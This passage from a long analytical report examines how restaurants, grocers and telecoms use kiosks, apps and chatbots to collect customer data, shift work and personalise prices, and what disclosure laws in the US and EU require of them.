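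While a phone was moving, the software generally recorded its location every 2.5 or 6 minutes, depending on the version of the app, even when the app was closed. Radar then inferred where each user lived and worked, usually making a first guess within a few days. It logged an event whenever a user arrived at or left home, work, a major sports venue or a branch of one of nine competitors. Tim Hortons received about ten of these events per user per day.

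Users had reason to believe the app tracked their location only while it was open. On Android phones, it asked for access to their location "while you are using the app". On iPhones, the request didn't mention when tracking would happen. From October 2019, the app's help pages told users that it used their location only while it was open, and the company corrected this a few days before the article came out. The company was more open about the purpose, since both requests mentioned "more relevant marketing & offers".

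Tim Hortons never sent those offers. It had considered, for example, sending Calgary promotions to a Montreal customer visiting Calgary, or a special offer to someone at a hockey game. But it turned to other priorities in July 2019, two months after the tracking began, and left the software running for most of another year. It used the data only in aggregate, to study how customers switched to competitors and how they moved from downtown to suburban restaurants during the pandemic.

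The commissioners concluded that Tim Hortons had no legitimate need for data it never used, and that the loss of privacy was out of proportion to any benefit from promoting coffee. A record of someone's movements can reveal visits to a clinic or a church, and a home address is especially sensitive for someone staying at a shelter for victims of domestic abuse. The commissioners pointed out that the company could have asked customers roughly where they lived and worked.

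The company permanently stopped the tracking in August 2020 and removed Radar's software the next month. It agreed to delete the data, and to have its vendors do the same, within a month after the end of the lawsuits that required it to keep the evidence. It also agreed to set up a privacy programme within a year, including an assessment before any new app or feature that might affect privacy. The remedy did not include a fine.

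Tim Hortons seems to have kept collecting location data because nobody switched the software off, not as part of a careful plan to exploit its customers. It couldn't produce any record of assessing the effect on privacy, either before the tracking began or after it lost interest in the data. Users were still exposed, because anyone who obtained the data could have worked out where they slept.

### A camera in a snack machine

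In February 2024 a vending machine at the University of Waterloo broke down and displayed an error message from a program with "FacialRecognition" in its name. Students complained to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, whose *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025) explains how the machines worked.

A camera in each machine sent continuous video to software that detected faces and counted people walking past. The software compared each face with a library of hundreds of thousands of others to estimate the person's age and gender. When somebody bought a snack, the machine uploaded the time, the item and the estimates to the manufacturer's cloud service, along with a map of where customers had touched the screen. At least a fifth of sales had no estimates, and the software's confidence in the others was only 60% to 80%.

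Despite the program's name, the software detected faces but didn't try to match them to named people. It held each image for a few milliseconds, and the investigation found no evidence that the vendors had kept any. The commissioner still found that the images were personal information, because they were clear enough to identify someone, and that the machines had collected them without permission or notice. Other Canadian commissioners had reached the same view of face-detection software in shopping mall directories.

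The university, which had 29 of the machines, didn't know about the software. It had hired a vending company, which got the machines from Mars, the candy maker. Mars had them made by Invenda, which used face software from another company. During the investigation the university named the wrong software company, and the commissioner had to revise the published report. Asking a deployer what its machines record may not be enough if it has never asked its vendors.

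### Vendors, advertisers and model training

A vendor's contract with the deployer largely determines what the vendor may do with the data it holds. Tim Hortons' contract with Radar shows how unclear the terms can be. One part limited Radar to using the data to provide services to the chain. Another let Radar use the information to improve its own products and disclose it in "aggregated or other de-identified form". Tim Hortons believed that the contract barred Radar from using the data for its own purposes. Radar first told the commissioners that the clause didn't cover location data, and later that it could have used the data. The commissioners accepted that it hadn't done so, but considered the contractual protection inadequate. Removing names from location data does little to protect people when their daily movements show where they live.

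Advertisers can receive data from the deployer or through a data broker. FTC staff found that companies could share customer data with other platforms and import more data to fill out customer profiles.

The clearest example of customer data being used to train a model is Amazon's labelling of data from its Just Walk Out shops. Customer-service transcripts would also be useful for training, since they contain thousands of real complaints and show which answers satisfied people. A clause like Radar's, which allows a vendor to improve its "other Company offerings", might well permit this use. A customer using a chatbot can't easily find out, because she hasn't seen the contract.

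### Larger orders when nobody is listening

A restaurant can use some of this data before the customer has finished ordering. When she adds a cheeseburger to the basket, the software can suggest fries based only on the basket's contents, without her name or past orders.

Ordering without a person can change what people buy even when the software makes no suggestions. In *The Effect of Social Interaction on Economic Transactions*, Goldfarb, McDevitt and colleagues (2015) studied the Swedish state alcohol monopoly as it converted some shops from counter service to self-service. Drinks with hard-to-pronounce names gained about 8% in market share. At a pizza business that introduced online ordering, customers then chose more complicated pizzas with more calories. The researchers argue that people avoid orders that might embarrass them in front of someone else. Since the Swedish shops had no screens,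 having no one listening may matter more than the screen itself.

Whether customers benefit is a matter of opinion. A shopper who buys the wine she wanted is better off, and so perhaps is someone who orders extra cheese without feeling judged. But embarrassment may have helped someone who was trying to eat less.

The size of the effect on spending is much less certain than kiosk sellers suggest. *At Your Service on the Table* (Tan and Netessine, 2020) studied a chain of full-service restaurants that put tablets on its tables. The average bill rose by only about 1%, but meals were about 10% shorter, so sales per minute at each table rose by about 11%. Grubbrr and Gong Cha credit kiosks with spending increases of 10% or more.

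Waiters already suggest desserts, so tablets may add less to the bill than kiosks do at a fast-food counter. The larger figures for kiosks may also reflect who uses them. If families with large orders prefer the kiosk and people buying a single coffee go to the counter, the average kiosk order will be bigger even if the kiosk has no effect. A difference-in-differences study of the average bill across all orders, counter and kiosk combined, would avoid this problem.

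A queue can also cancel the effect, since people in Lee and Lu's experiment ordered less as a line formed. A kiosk may therefore sell the most extras per customer when the restaurant is quiet, such as in the middle of the afternoon.

### Forecasts, rotas and arrivals

Order records also help a restaurant decide how much to cook and how many people to schedule. If it has averaged 90 meals between noon and one on recent Fridays, and 40 between two and three, the manager can plan the shift around those numbers. Customers wait less and the kitchen throws away less food. Employees' shifts may become shorter and more closely matched to the rush. This forecast needs only totals, so it gives a company little reason to keep a record of each customer.

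Location data can also help the customer. CX Dive reports that McDonald's uses geofencing, which detects when a phone crosses a boundary drawn on a map, to speed up mobile orders through its Ready on Arrival system. The restaurant can start cooking when the customer is nearby, so the fries are less likely to go cold. The chain says waits have become shorter and customers are more satisfied. This requires knowing where a phone is for perhaps ten minutes after an order. Tim Hortons also promised convenience, but it collected the locations of people who had not ordered anything.

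### When a coupon is a price rise

Companies can also use a customer's history to decide which offers she gets. This is personalised pricing, which means using data about a person to set their price or discount. In an example from FTC staff, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they will probably buy the product anyway, and sends discount codes to customers it seems to be losing. The regular customers pay more than those who use the codes, even though their own price hasn't gone up.

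Suppose one customer will pay up to $8 for a burger and another only $6, and each burger costs $5 to make. If the restaurant must charge both the same price, it does best at $8, selling one burger for a $3 profit. At $6 it would sell two but make only $2. If the restaurant can use data from the app to identify the customer who will pay only $6, it can send her a $2 coupon and make $4 in total. She gets a burger she would otherwise have gone without, and the other customer still pays $8.

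If a burger costs only $3 to make, the best single price is $6, because two sales at $6 bring in $6 of profit and one sale at $8 brings in $5. With the app, the restaurant can raise the menu price to $8 and send the careful customer the same $2 coupon, for a total profit of $8. She pays what she paid before, and the other customer pays $2 more. The coupon is the same in both cases, so neither customer can tell from her phone whether the app has lowered a price or raised one. They would need to know what the restaurant would charge without the app.

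According to FTC staff, several makers of pricing tools told clients to expect revenue growth of 2% to 5%, and several claimed an increase in profit margins of 1% to 4%. These are sales claims. Margins rise only when prices rise or costs fall, so selling more at the same price isn't enough by itself.

The staff found that the companies they studied had at least 250 clients, including grocery chains, clothes shops and convenience stores. They didn't establish how many of those clients charged different people different prices, and some of the companies objected that their tools weren't designed to do so. Most of the examples in the summaries describe what a business could do. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, complained that the agency had rushed to meet a political deadline, publishing "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings"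 before completing its study. He was right about the evidence, since the summaries show that the tools exist and that shops buy them but contain little information on what customers pay.

### The Instacart price tests

Better evidence that customers see different prices comes from volunteers who compared their screens. In September 2025 they filled identical baskets at the same time and from the same shop on Instacart, an American app for ordering groceries from supermarkets. The think tank Groundwork Collaborative ran five tests, at three Safeway and two Target shops, with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union, and described them in *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). Of the 437 participants, 193 supplied complete and correct screenshots.

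About three quarters of the items had more than one price. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. For items with several prices, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and basket totals differed by about 7%. A bottle of ketchup cost everyone $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price varied from $5.29 to $5.59, so some shoppers appeared to be getting a bigger discount.

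Location didn't cause these price differences, because fourteen of the volunteers sat in the same room and their results matched those of people taking part by video. Losing more than half of the submissions weakens the study, but it is unlikely to have produced several prices for the same eggs.

The tests are much weaker evidence of personalised pricing. The researchers found no meaningful price differences by age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart. Instacart said it assigned shoppers to prices at random, on behalf of ten retail partners, without using personal data. The results are consistent with that, though a sample of 193 people spread over five tests could miss a small effect. Instacart also told the researchers that brands advertising on its platform "may use behavioral data" to decide on discounts, which would count as personalised pricing.

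The most quoted figure, that the practice could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, is probably too high. It is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimated such a household spends annually. A household would lose that much only if it got the most expensive basket every week, and only compared with one that always got the cheapest. If Instacart assigned prices at random each time, the gains and losses would largely cancel out.

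The tests didn't establish the normal price, so it's unclear whether shoppers paid more overall. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, which could mean the others were getting a discount. At a Target in Ohio, nearly 63% saw one of the two lowest basket totals, which could mean the others were paying extra.

A company can still learn from random price tests how high a price shoppers will accept, and use that to set everyone's prices. Instacart told retailers in its marketing that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and that the price changes were "negligible". Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart, and Instacart then admitted copying Target's public prices and adding a charge to cover its costs.

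Instacart had offered its price-testing service since 2023. It ended the service on 22 December 2025, two weeks after the study came out, and acknowledged that the tests had left people questioning its prices, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Retailers and brands may still test different discounts and promotions on Instacart customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Shoppers at the same shop could therefore still pay different amounts for the same eggs.

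In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed to warn businesses that using personal data to set prices without disclosing it could be illegal (Hong, *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’*, 2026). The agency said it couldn't ban the practice under its present powers (TechSpot, *The FTC is cracking down on companies*, 2026). In October it ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data in pricing (FTC, 2026). They include Instacart, DoorDash, Target and Walmart (Groundwork Collaborative, *Statement From Groundwork’s Lindsay Owens on FTC’s Personalized Pricing Inquiry*, 2026). These companies sell to the public, so their answers should be more informative than those from the makers of pricing tools.

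The Instacart tests covered supermarkets, and restaurant apps may work differently. Researchers could find out cheaply by asking thirty people to open the same fast-food app in the same place at the same time, and comparing the menu prices and offers they see. The group would need to include regular customers and people who had stopped coming, since a company has the most reason to treat them differently.

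### When the exchange is fair

Companies defend data collection by pointing to what customers get in return, and some of the benefits are real. Borden told investors that loyalty members get more value from McDonald's, and a customer who earns free fries with points would probably agree. An app that stores a "no onions" preference spares the customer from finding the button again, which removes some of the work that self-service gave her. Someone who never eats meat is better off with an offer for a bean burger than one for bacon.

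Fraud control is also a good reason to keep some records. An app that stores payment cards should flag an order for ten meals placed on a customer's account from an unfamiliar phone in another city. To do that, the company needs to know which device she normally uses and where the order is coming from. It doesn't need to track her location between orders or share her device data with its marketing department.

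The strongest defence of collecting this data is that customers trade it knowingly, but they don't always know what they are giving up or get anything in return. Someone who types in a phone number to collect points should expect the restaurant to keep a list of what she bought, but is less likely to expect a record of what she nearly bought. Tim Hortons users agreed to share their location for better offers, but they didn't know how much they were sharing, and the offers never came. People who bought a snack at Waterloo got nothing in exchange for having a camera guess their age, and had no chance to refuse.

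Whether the exchange is fair also depends on what happens to people who decline it. If a restaurant charges $8 at the counter and $6 in its app, a customer who eats there ten times a month pays an extra $240 a year to stay out of the app's records. The difference may be a discount for members or a charge for privacy, depending on whether the counter price would have been $8 without the app.

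## Is any of this hidden, and from whom?

Only the restaurant knows whether its $6 app price is a real discount, and it has little reason to tell its customers. Critics might call that covert, but the word can mean at least four things, some worse than others.

A deployer can deny an effect, as Tim Hortons did when its help pages told users that the app tracked them only while it was open. It can leave an effect unmentioned, like a shop that installs self-checkouts and says nothing about staff schedules. It can disclose an effect where the people affected won't look, such as in a privacy policy or on a quarterly earnings call with investors. Or it may have nothing to disclose because it never measured the effect.

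Denial is the most serious of these, but the person making it isn't necessarily lying. Whoever wrote the Tim Hortons help page may not have known what the tracking software did. Failing to measure an effect is usually more careless than dishonest, unless the deployer makes confident claims about it.

### One system, several audiences

It is easiest to accuse a company of concealment when it describes the same system differently to different people. Shake Shack, an American burger chain, lists "SKIP THE LINE" first among its app's features, but it tells investors more about sales. Salon's *Our evolving relationship with self-checkouts and self-service kiosks* reports that in 2024 the chief executive, Rob Lynch, told investors that a kiosk always suggests the milkshake or the fries, which an employee with 40 people in line may not do. *Shake Shack redraws digital line around kiosks* (Cansler,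 2026) reports that the chain now counts kiosks as a digital channel alongside its app and website, because it controls its contact with the customer in all three.

Larry Roberts, chief executive of the Californian chicken chain El Pollo Loco, also talked to investors about labour around the end of 2023, when only 11 of the chain's restaurants had kiosks, according to Restaurant Business' *Fast food chains, and their customers, embrace the kiosk*.

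Within about six months, T-Mobile, an American mobile network, addressed customers, investors and staff about its T-Life app. Customers can use T-Life to buy phones, change plans and ask an AI assistant questions. PhoneArena describes the assistant in *T-Mobile T-Life is now what customers wanted it to be*. T-Mobile promised customers that they could switch from another network in 15 minutes (*T‑Mobile Transforms Switching, Puts Customers in the Driver’s Seat*, 2025). T-Mobile (2026) then told investors how much it expected to earn from digital systems and AI. In May, The Mobile Report (2026) published an email in which Jon Freier, the chief operating officer, told staff that the company was dropping its older sales systems.

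Commonwealth Bank of Australia's statements about its voice bot form a similar pair. *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025) reports what the bank said about the benefits to customers, and Lee's article in The Nightly reports what it said about calls.

| System | To customers or the public | To investors or staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant kiosks and apps | Shake Shack, undated: "SKIP THE LINE" | El Pollo Loco to investors, about late 2023: once more than half of customers use kiosks, "you can start looking at labor hours". Shake Shack to investors, 2024: kiosks "guarantee" upselling. Shake Shack to investors, late 2026: kiosks let it "track purchase behavior" | Shake Shack, Restaurant Business, Salon, Cansler |
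| T-Mobile's app | March 2026: "fewer steps and more control" | Investors, February 2026: nearly $3 billion in added earnings from digitalisation and AI by the end of 2027. Staff, May 2026: "time's up" for those who resist the app | T-Mobile, T-Mobile, The Mobile Report |
| T-Mobile's chatbot | Undated: quicker answers, with human support still available | Investors, early 2026: customer-service contacts per account down from 7 to 3.3 in four years, with a cut of 75% as the target | PhoneArena, CX Dive |
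| Commonwealth Bank's voice bot | Mid-2025: AI makes support easier and faster | Staff, July 2025: 45 jobs are redundant because the bot has cut calls. Staff, August 2025: they aren't redundant | Campbell, Lee |

Only the bank contradicted itself. An app can save customers some steps and also make money for its owner, and T-Mobile's email to staff supports what it tells customers. Freier wrote that upgrades in the app took 25% less system time and half as many clicks, and he put customer satisfaction ahead of revenue. He probably believes the customer pitch, since he repeated it internally. He also wrote that people who join through the app make 30% fewer support calls, but this is less persuasive because people who are happy to join that way may also be less inclined to phone.

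Staff dispute who is doing the work. According to the Miami Herald, one wrote that customers aren't the ones using the app, "WE ARE". T-Mobile's own numbers fit that complaint. At the end of 2025, 73% of upgrades went through the app, but 39% were self-service. If both are shares of all upgrades, employees helped with the other 34%, nearly half of those in the app. Freier's figures for time and clicks may also leave out the slowest part. Android Authority's *Your local T-Mobile store could soon be reduced to T-Life tech support* (2026) describes an employee's account of spending 45 minutes on a customer's Apple password before she could sign in.

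### The deployers' defence

Deployers can reasonably reply that much of this is public. Anyone can look up what executives said on an earnings call or read a privacy policy. When a trade journalist emailed Shake Shack about its kiosks, a spokesperson explained how the chain recognises customers and what it learns from their past orders. Shops also don't normally explain their staffing to customers. Nobody considers a restaurant secretive for buying a faster oven without telling customers that it now needs one cook fewer.

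Convenience is also a real motive, even where it isn't the main one. In Cho's *Computerized ordering crashes human employment*, Korean restaurants that bought kiosks mainly to cut labour costs ranked shorter queues third among their reasons. Sometimes the same feature benefits both the business and its customers. Zietz, the kiosk seller, told Restaurant Dive that customers add items because they feel in control of the order, and that feeling is also one of the things they like about kiosks.

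A kiosk that the payments company Square launched in October 2026 works similarly. Customers can ask it about allergies, and it suggests extras based on the time of day and what is already in the basket, according to QSR Web's *Square launches AI-powered kiosk for QSR's* (2026). Square tells restaurants the kiosk will shorten lines, raise the average order and free employees for hospitality. A customer who wants a quick, accurate answer about peanuts would not object to most of these aims.

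Customers can save money too. Lynch said that Shake Shack's best-value offers are in its app, although the app brings in less than a tenth of its business, according to Restaurant Business. He also said that app users are worth much more to the company over time. Customers might accept that if they pay less for their food.

Finally, staffing often doesn't fall. Lynch said Shake Shack moved its cashiers to work in the dining area or kitchen, or to deliver food to customers. An analyst quoted by Salon said the labour that kiosks save often goes into app and delivery orders, which make restaurants more complex. On this view, investors have more reason than customers to feel misled. Roberts was describing savings his company might look for, and executives have an incentive to make such savings sound close.

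The defence is strongest on staffing and weakest in its claim that publication is enough, because a customer choosing between a kiosk and a counter won't stop to read a transcript. Public statements do help journalists and unions, who can repeat what they read. The oven comparison is fair for staffing but poor for data, since an oven doesn't record who ate.

### Three questions

Ordinary silence becomes concealment when the missing information matters to someone. Testing the defence therefore means asking whether the information would change the customer's choice, whether she could find it when she chooses, and whether the deployer had it.

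"Covert" is a fair word when the deployer has information about an effect, customers can't see that effect themselves, and the information would change their choices. If it would change few choices, "unmentioned" is fairer. If customers can already see the effect, neither word fits. A deployer can't hide information it never had, though people may reasonably ask why it didn't look. Whether silence also breaks the law is a separate question. The same test works for employees, whose choices are about their jobs.

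### Work: mostly in plain sight

A customer at a kiosk can see that she is doing the ordering, whether or not she likes it, so a notice telling her that she is now doing a cashier's job would add little. Neither "covert" nor "unmentioned" describes the basic transfer of work to customers through kiosks, self-checkouts and ordering apps.

Customers usually can't tell from the chat window how likely a chatbot is to waste their time, though experiments by Kagan and colleagues suggest that knowing the odds would affect whether they use it. Large deployers often have something close to those odds. T-Mobile, for example, tracks contacts per account to one decimal place. Like the containment rate, that number improves when customers give up. It also began falling before the T-Life app existed, a decline the company credits to better tools for its employees.

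The word "covert" would fit a company that knew its chatbot solved only two in five requests and still presented it as the fastest way to get help. There is no public evidence that T-Mobile's chatbot performs that badly, and T-Mobile tells customers they can still reach a person.

Companies can also fail to mention that customers can get help from staff instead. T-Mobile planned to make employees complete every upgrade and new line through the app from August 2026, and every new account by October. According to Android Authority's *The days of walking into a T-Mobile store may be numbered* (2026), a leaked roadmap showed that the app would become the main way to manage accounts by the end of the year. After the leak, a spokesperson said staff would use other means to help anyone who couldn't use the app. Some employees apparently hadn't heard of this.

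Whether a customer with a smashed phone screen can buy anything depends on that information. T-Mobile gave it to a technology site, but she was unlikely to read it there, and a shop assistant who didn't know it couldn't tell her. The company may have been disorganised rather than secretive, but the effect on her is the same, and the information is better described as "buried" than "unmentioned".

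The most serious accusation about work comes from the Canadian grocery union, which says some companies understaff their tills on purpose to push shoppers towards the machines. If that is true, "covert" is the right word, because shoppers pick the machine to avoid the queue and can't tell that the shop created it deliberately. But this remains the union's claim, and a long queue doesn't prove it, since a shop that can't hire enough cashiers would have one too.

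### Staffing: unmentioned to customers, sometimes hidden from staff

Salon cites a July 2024 survey for Newsweek in which 62% disliked self-checkout because it takes away a cashier's job, more than the 40% who preferred speaking to someone. These people formed that belief without any disclosure, and many of them use the machines anyway, so a disclosure confirming it would probably change few choices. Some customers might even be relieved by what a disclosure said. If Dave's Hot Chicken put up a sign saying that its kiosks had produced no significant saving in labour, a customer who had avoided them for the cashier's sake could start using them.

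Many deployers also know their payroll but not how much of any change the machines caused. Roberts could have found out by comparing the 11 restaurants that had kiosks with the 10 due to get them. Checkers & Rally's, a drive-through burger chain, has partial evidence because it counts the voice orders that need an employee's help. *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that this number has halved since January 2026, but fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean fewer staff hours. For customers, most effects on staffing are therefore best described as "unmentioned".

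Employees have more at stake. A cashier who learns that her shop will need fewer till hours next spring can ask for training, look for another job or bring in her union. She can't work this out from an earnings call, because executives speak about the whole company. Her employer often knows, because somebody has to approve the budget for the machines and estimate what they will save.

Commonwealth Bank is the best documented case. The Finance Sector Union says the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes while staff could see calls rising. The bank would have had the figures, which bore directly on 45 jobs, but employees couldn't get them. If the union's account is right, the bank concealed the volumes from its staff.

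The union called the bank's claim that the bot had reduced calls "an outright lie", which would make it a denial, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The bot could have taken 2,000 calls a week while other calls rose by more, in which case the bank was right about the bot's effect but mistaken that the workload had fallen. Lee reports that the bank eventually conceded that calls had risen.

The bank apparently hadn't worked out whether it needed the 45 people. In July it told Information Age that work can change with technology and that it reviews the skills it needs. The union said that after the bank reversed the decision, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would go on for months. Full disclosure in July would have given staff the call figures but no sound estimate of how many people the bank needed, since the bank didn't have one.

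T-Mobile was much more open with its employees about the change itself. Freier gave them the dates when they would lose the old systems and told "hard-core" resisters that they had no choice. He didn't mention jobs, which employees were worried about. The company's public answer was that frontline staff remain "essential". It has told investors to expect almost $3 billion in added earnings, but that could come from higher sales as well as lower costs, and Freier reported more revenue from new accounts in the app. In these statements, T-Mobile doesn't mention any effect on jobs in its shops, and there may not be one.

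### Data: where the word fits best

Some data collection is obvious. A Shake Shack customer who types her phone number into a kiosk to claim free fries can leave the number out and still order. She is less likely to know why the company wants it. Shake Shack's finance chief, Michelle Hook, told shareholders that the company's own channels let it "capture valuable guest data" and raise what each customer is worth over time. Most people would probably take the fries even if they knew this, so "unmentioned" is a fair description of the purpose.

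Some customers would order at the counter if they knew that a kiosk can log what they nearly bought, or that a company can combine their orders with data from a broker. The deployer may disclose this in its privacy policy, which is public but hard to read at a touchscreen while other people wait in line. Information is usually buried this way, and nobody has to intend it. Lawyers may sincerely believe that a 20-page policy tells customers everything.

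Deployers can rarely claim they didn't know about data collection, because companies tend to know about data they pay to collect. Executives who describe that data to investors as valuable also answer the third question. The exception is a deployer whose vendor collected data without telling it, as happened with the University of Waterloo's snack machines, though the university could have asked the vendor.

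"Covert" fits best where the data changes what a customer pays. She would want to know that the person behind her has a lower price for the same burger, but she can't see that person's phone, and the company set both prices. Instacart's price tests also fit, even if it assigned the prices at random, because it told retailers that shoppers were unaware of them. A restaurant that offers everyone who installs its app the same $6 burger isn't being covert, because anyone can see the offer. But if it raised the counter price to $8 to make the offer look like a discount, it hid the fact customers need to tell whether the app saves them money.

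## What must deployers already disclose?

A restaurant that raises its counter prices to make its app look cheaper hides something customers would want to know, but it isn't necessarily breaking the law. Businesses have no general duty to disclose every fact that might change a customer's mind. They must not deceive people, and a growing set of rules requires them to give specific notices about machines, recordings, faces, voices and prices. Some of these duties fall on the vendor that built the system rather than the deployer.

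### When silence counts as deception

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the business meant to mislead.

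An omission usually becomes deceptive when a business has told only part of the truth. If a chain knows that its chatbot solves only two problems in five, advertising it as the quickest way to get help gives a false impression unless the advertisement includes that figure. Complete silence is harder to challenge as deceptive. In its 1984 International Harvester decision, the Federal Trade Commission considered tractors that could spray hot fuel when a driver loosened the fuel cap. It decided that the company's silence about the hazard wasn't deceptive, because sellers leave countless things unsaid and customers draw no particular conclusion from most of them. It found the failure to warn unfair instead. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

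By these standards, a restaurant that installs kiosks without telling customers about its staff schedules is probably neither deceiving nor injuring them. An app that crosses out an "original" price nobody ever paid is making a false claim. The law is stricter than the everyday sense of "covert" in one respect, because a deployer can break it unknowingly. A deployer that promises customers it collects no images can mislead them even if its vendor never told it about the camera.

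The agency's August 2026 proposal to warn businesses about undisclosed personalised pricing seems to treat these prices as half-truths, because a shopper who sees eggs at $4.79 normally assumes that the person next to her sees the same price.

EU law is stricter than US law about failing to disclose information. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading omissions as well as misleading actions, and a trader can break it by giving important information unclearly or too late. Disclosing something only deep in a privacy policy is therefore a weaker defence in the EU than in the US.

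### That a machine is answering

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The EU postponed other parts of the Act through an amending regulation of 8 July, published in its Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Most of the rules for "high-risk" systems now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as lifts start in August 2028. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* says the delay leaves Article 50 largely untouched. The deadline for systems already on the market to add machine-readable marks to the text, sound and images they generate passed on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

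The duty to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system falls on its provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A chain that commissions a chatbot and gives it the chain's name is a provider and must give this notice, but a café that uses a vendor's branded chatbot is only a deployer and doesn't have to. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also treat a company as a provider if it retrains someone else's system and relaunches it under its own brand. Large chains that name their own assistants will therefore often be providers.

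Applied to shops and restaurants, the guidelines lead to these results:

| System | Must someone disclose the AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Touchscreen kiosk with fixed menus | No | No AI holds an exchange with the customer |
| AI that suggests fries with the burger | No | Recommender systems don't count as direct interaction |
| Chat window that sends fixed replies by rule | No | Simple automatic replies aren't AI systems |
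| Chatbot or drive-through voice agent built on a language model | Yes | It answers the customer directly |
| AI that drafts replies for a human agent | No, if the agent reviews and sends them | The customer is dealing with the agent |
| Customer's own AI agent phoning a restaurant | Yes, to the employee who picks up | The agent must also disclose whom it is acting for |

Article 50 gives customers a right to know about the AI, but not about a remote worker who takes their order behind an automatic-sounding voice.

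The notice must come no later than the start of the interaction. For a phone agent, the guidelines suggest a spoken sentence. A distinctive tone isn't enough by itself, and neither is the word "assistant", a clause in the terms and conditions, or a general statement that a website uses AI. One prominent notice will usually do, but the Commission thinks customers are likely to need reminders in riskier settings, such as complaints handling. The system must also disclose what it is whenever a customer asks.

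Providers can skip the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with AI. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets this exception so narrowly that a shop could hardly use it. There must be almost no doubt that the AI is obvious, and the exception doesn't cover systems open to the general public, including children and older people, who may find it less obvious. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the exception more loosely. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

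American states have put the same idea into law in very different ways. The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it only if the customer clearly and unambiguously asks. A business that discloses the AI at the outset and throughout is safe from enforcement, while one that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to $2,500 per violation. A business also cannot escape Utah's other consumer-protection laws by arguing that the AI made the misleading statement.

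Maine's disclosure law applies even if the customer doesn't ask whether she is dealing with a human. It took effect in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). Under the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025), businesses may not use a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think she is dealing with a human, unless they notify her clearly and conspicuously. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* points out that the law doesn't specify when or how often businesses must give this notice.

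California's bot law is older and narrower. It bans people from using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote. A business that discloses the bot isn't liable, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025). That bill would have amended the law, but it stalled in committee in August 2025. The state's newer chatbot law, in effect since January 2026, covers companion bots, which people use for company or emotional support (Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026)). Washington has passed a similar law that starts in January 2027 and excludes bots used only for customer service (National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026)).

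Suppose a restaurant's AI phone agent has a natural voice, introduces itself as Amy and takes a pizza order. In the EU, the provider must make sure the customer learns that Amy is AI at the start of the call. In Maine, the restaurant must tell the customer if a reasonable customer could mistake Amy for a person. In Utah, the restaurant has to tell the customer only if asked, and "Can I talk to somebody?" may not be a clear enough question. California's bot law doesn't cover the call because it applies only online.

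### Who is listening, and what they keep

Privacy laws already require deployers to tell customers what they collect. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that collects personal data has to explain why it is collecting the data, who will receive it and how long the company will keep it. California requires a notice at or before the point of collection. A deployer can often meet much of either requirement with a short notice and a link to a longer policy, so the details end up in a document that few people read.

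Both sets of rules also cover automated decisions, but only significant ones. California's regulations, which businesses must comply with from January 2027, apply to decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. They cover an algorithm that decides whom a restaurant hires, but not one that decides which customers get a coupon.

Faces and voices get more protection. Article 50 of the AI Act requires deployers, not providers, to tell people when an AI system is inferring their emotions or using biometric data to categorize them. A European shop with a snack machine like the University of Waterloo's, which used a camera to guess buyers' age and gender, would probably have to tell buyers that the system was running, though it wouldn't have to say why.

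Illinois goes further with its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers voiceprints (measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker). A business must tell customers what it collects, why and for how long, and get their written consent, as Top Class Actions explains. People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

A lawsuit filed in March 2024 accuses Domino's and its voice-ordering vendor, ConverseNow, of taking voiceprints without this consent at at least 57 Illinois restaurants (*Domino's Illegally Captures Illinois Customers' Voiceprints During Calls, Class Action Says*). If each of the 57 had taken calls from 1,000 different people, the claim would come to $57 million even at the lower rate. The customers would first have to show that the software made voiceprints, since an ordinary recording isn't one.

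The strongest legal pressure on deployers of voice agents comes from the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967. It bans eavesdropping on a call without the consent of everyone on it, and callers can sue for $5,000 per violation. Someone taking part in a call can't eavesdrop on it, so many of the cases depend on whether the company supplying the voice agent counts as part of the restaurant or as an outsider.

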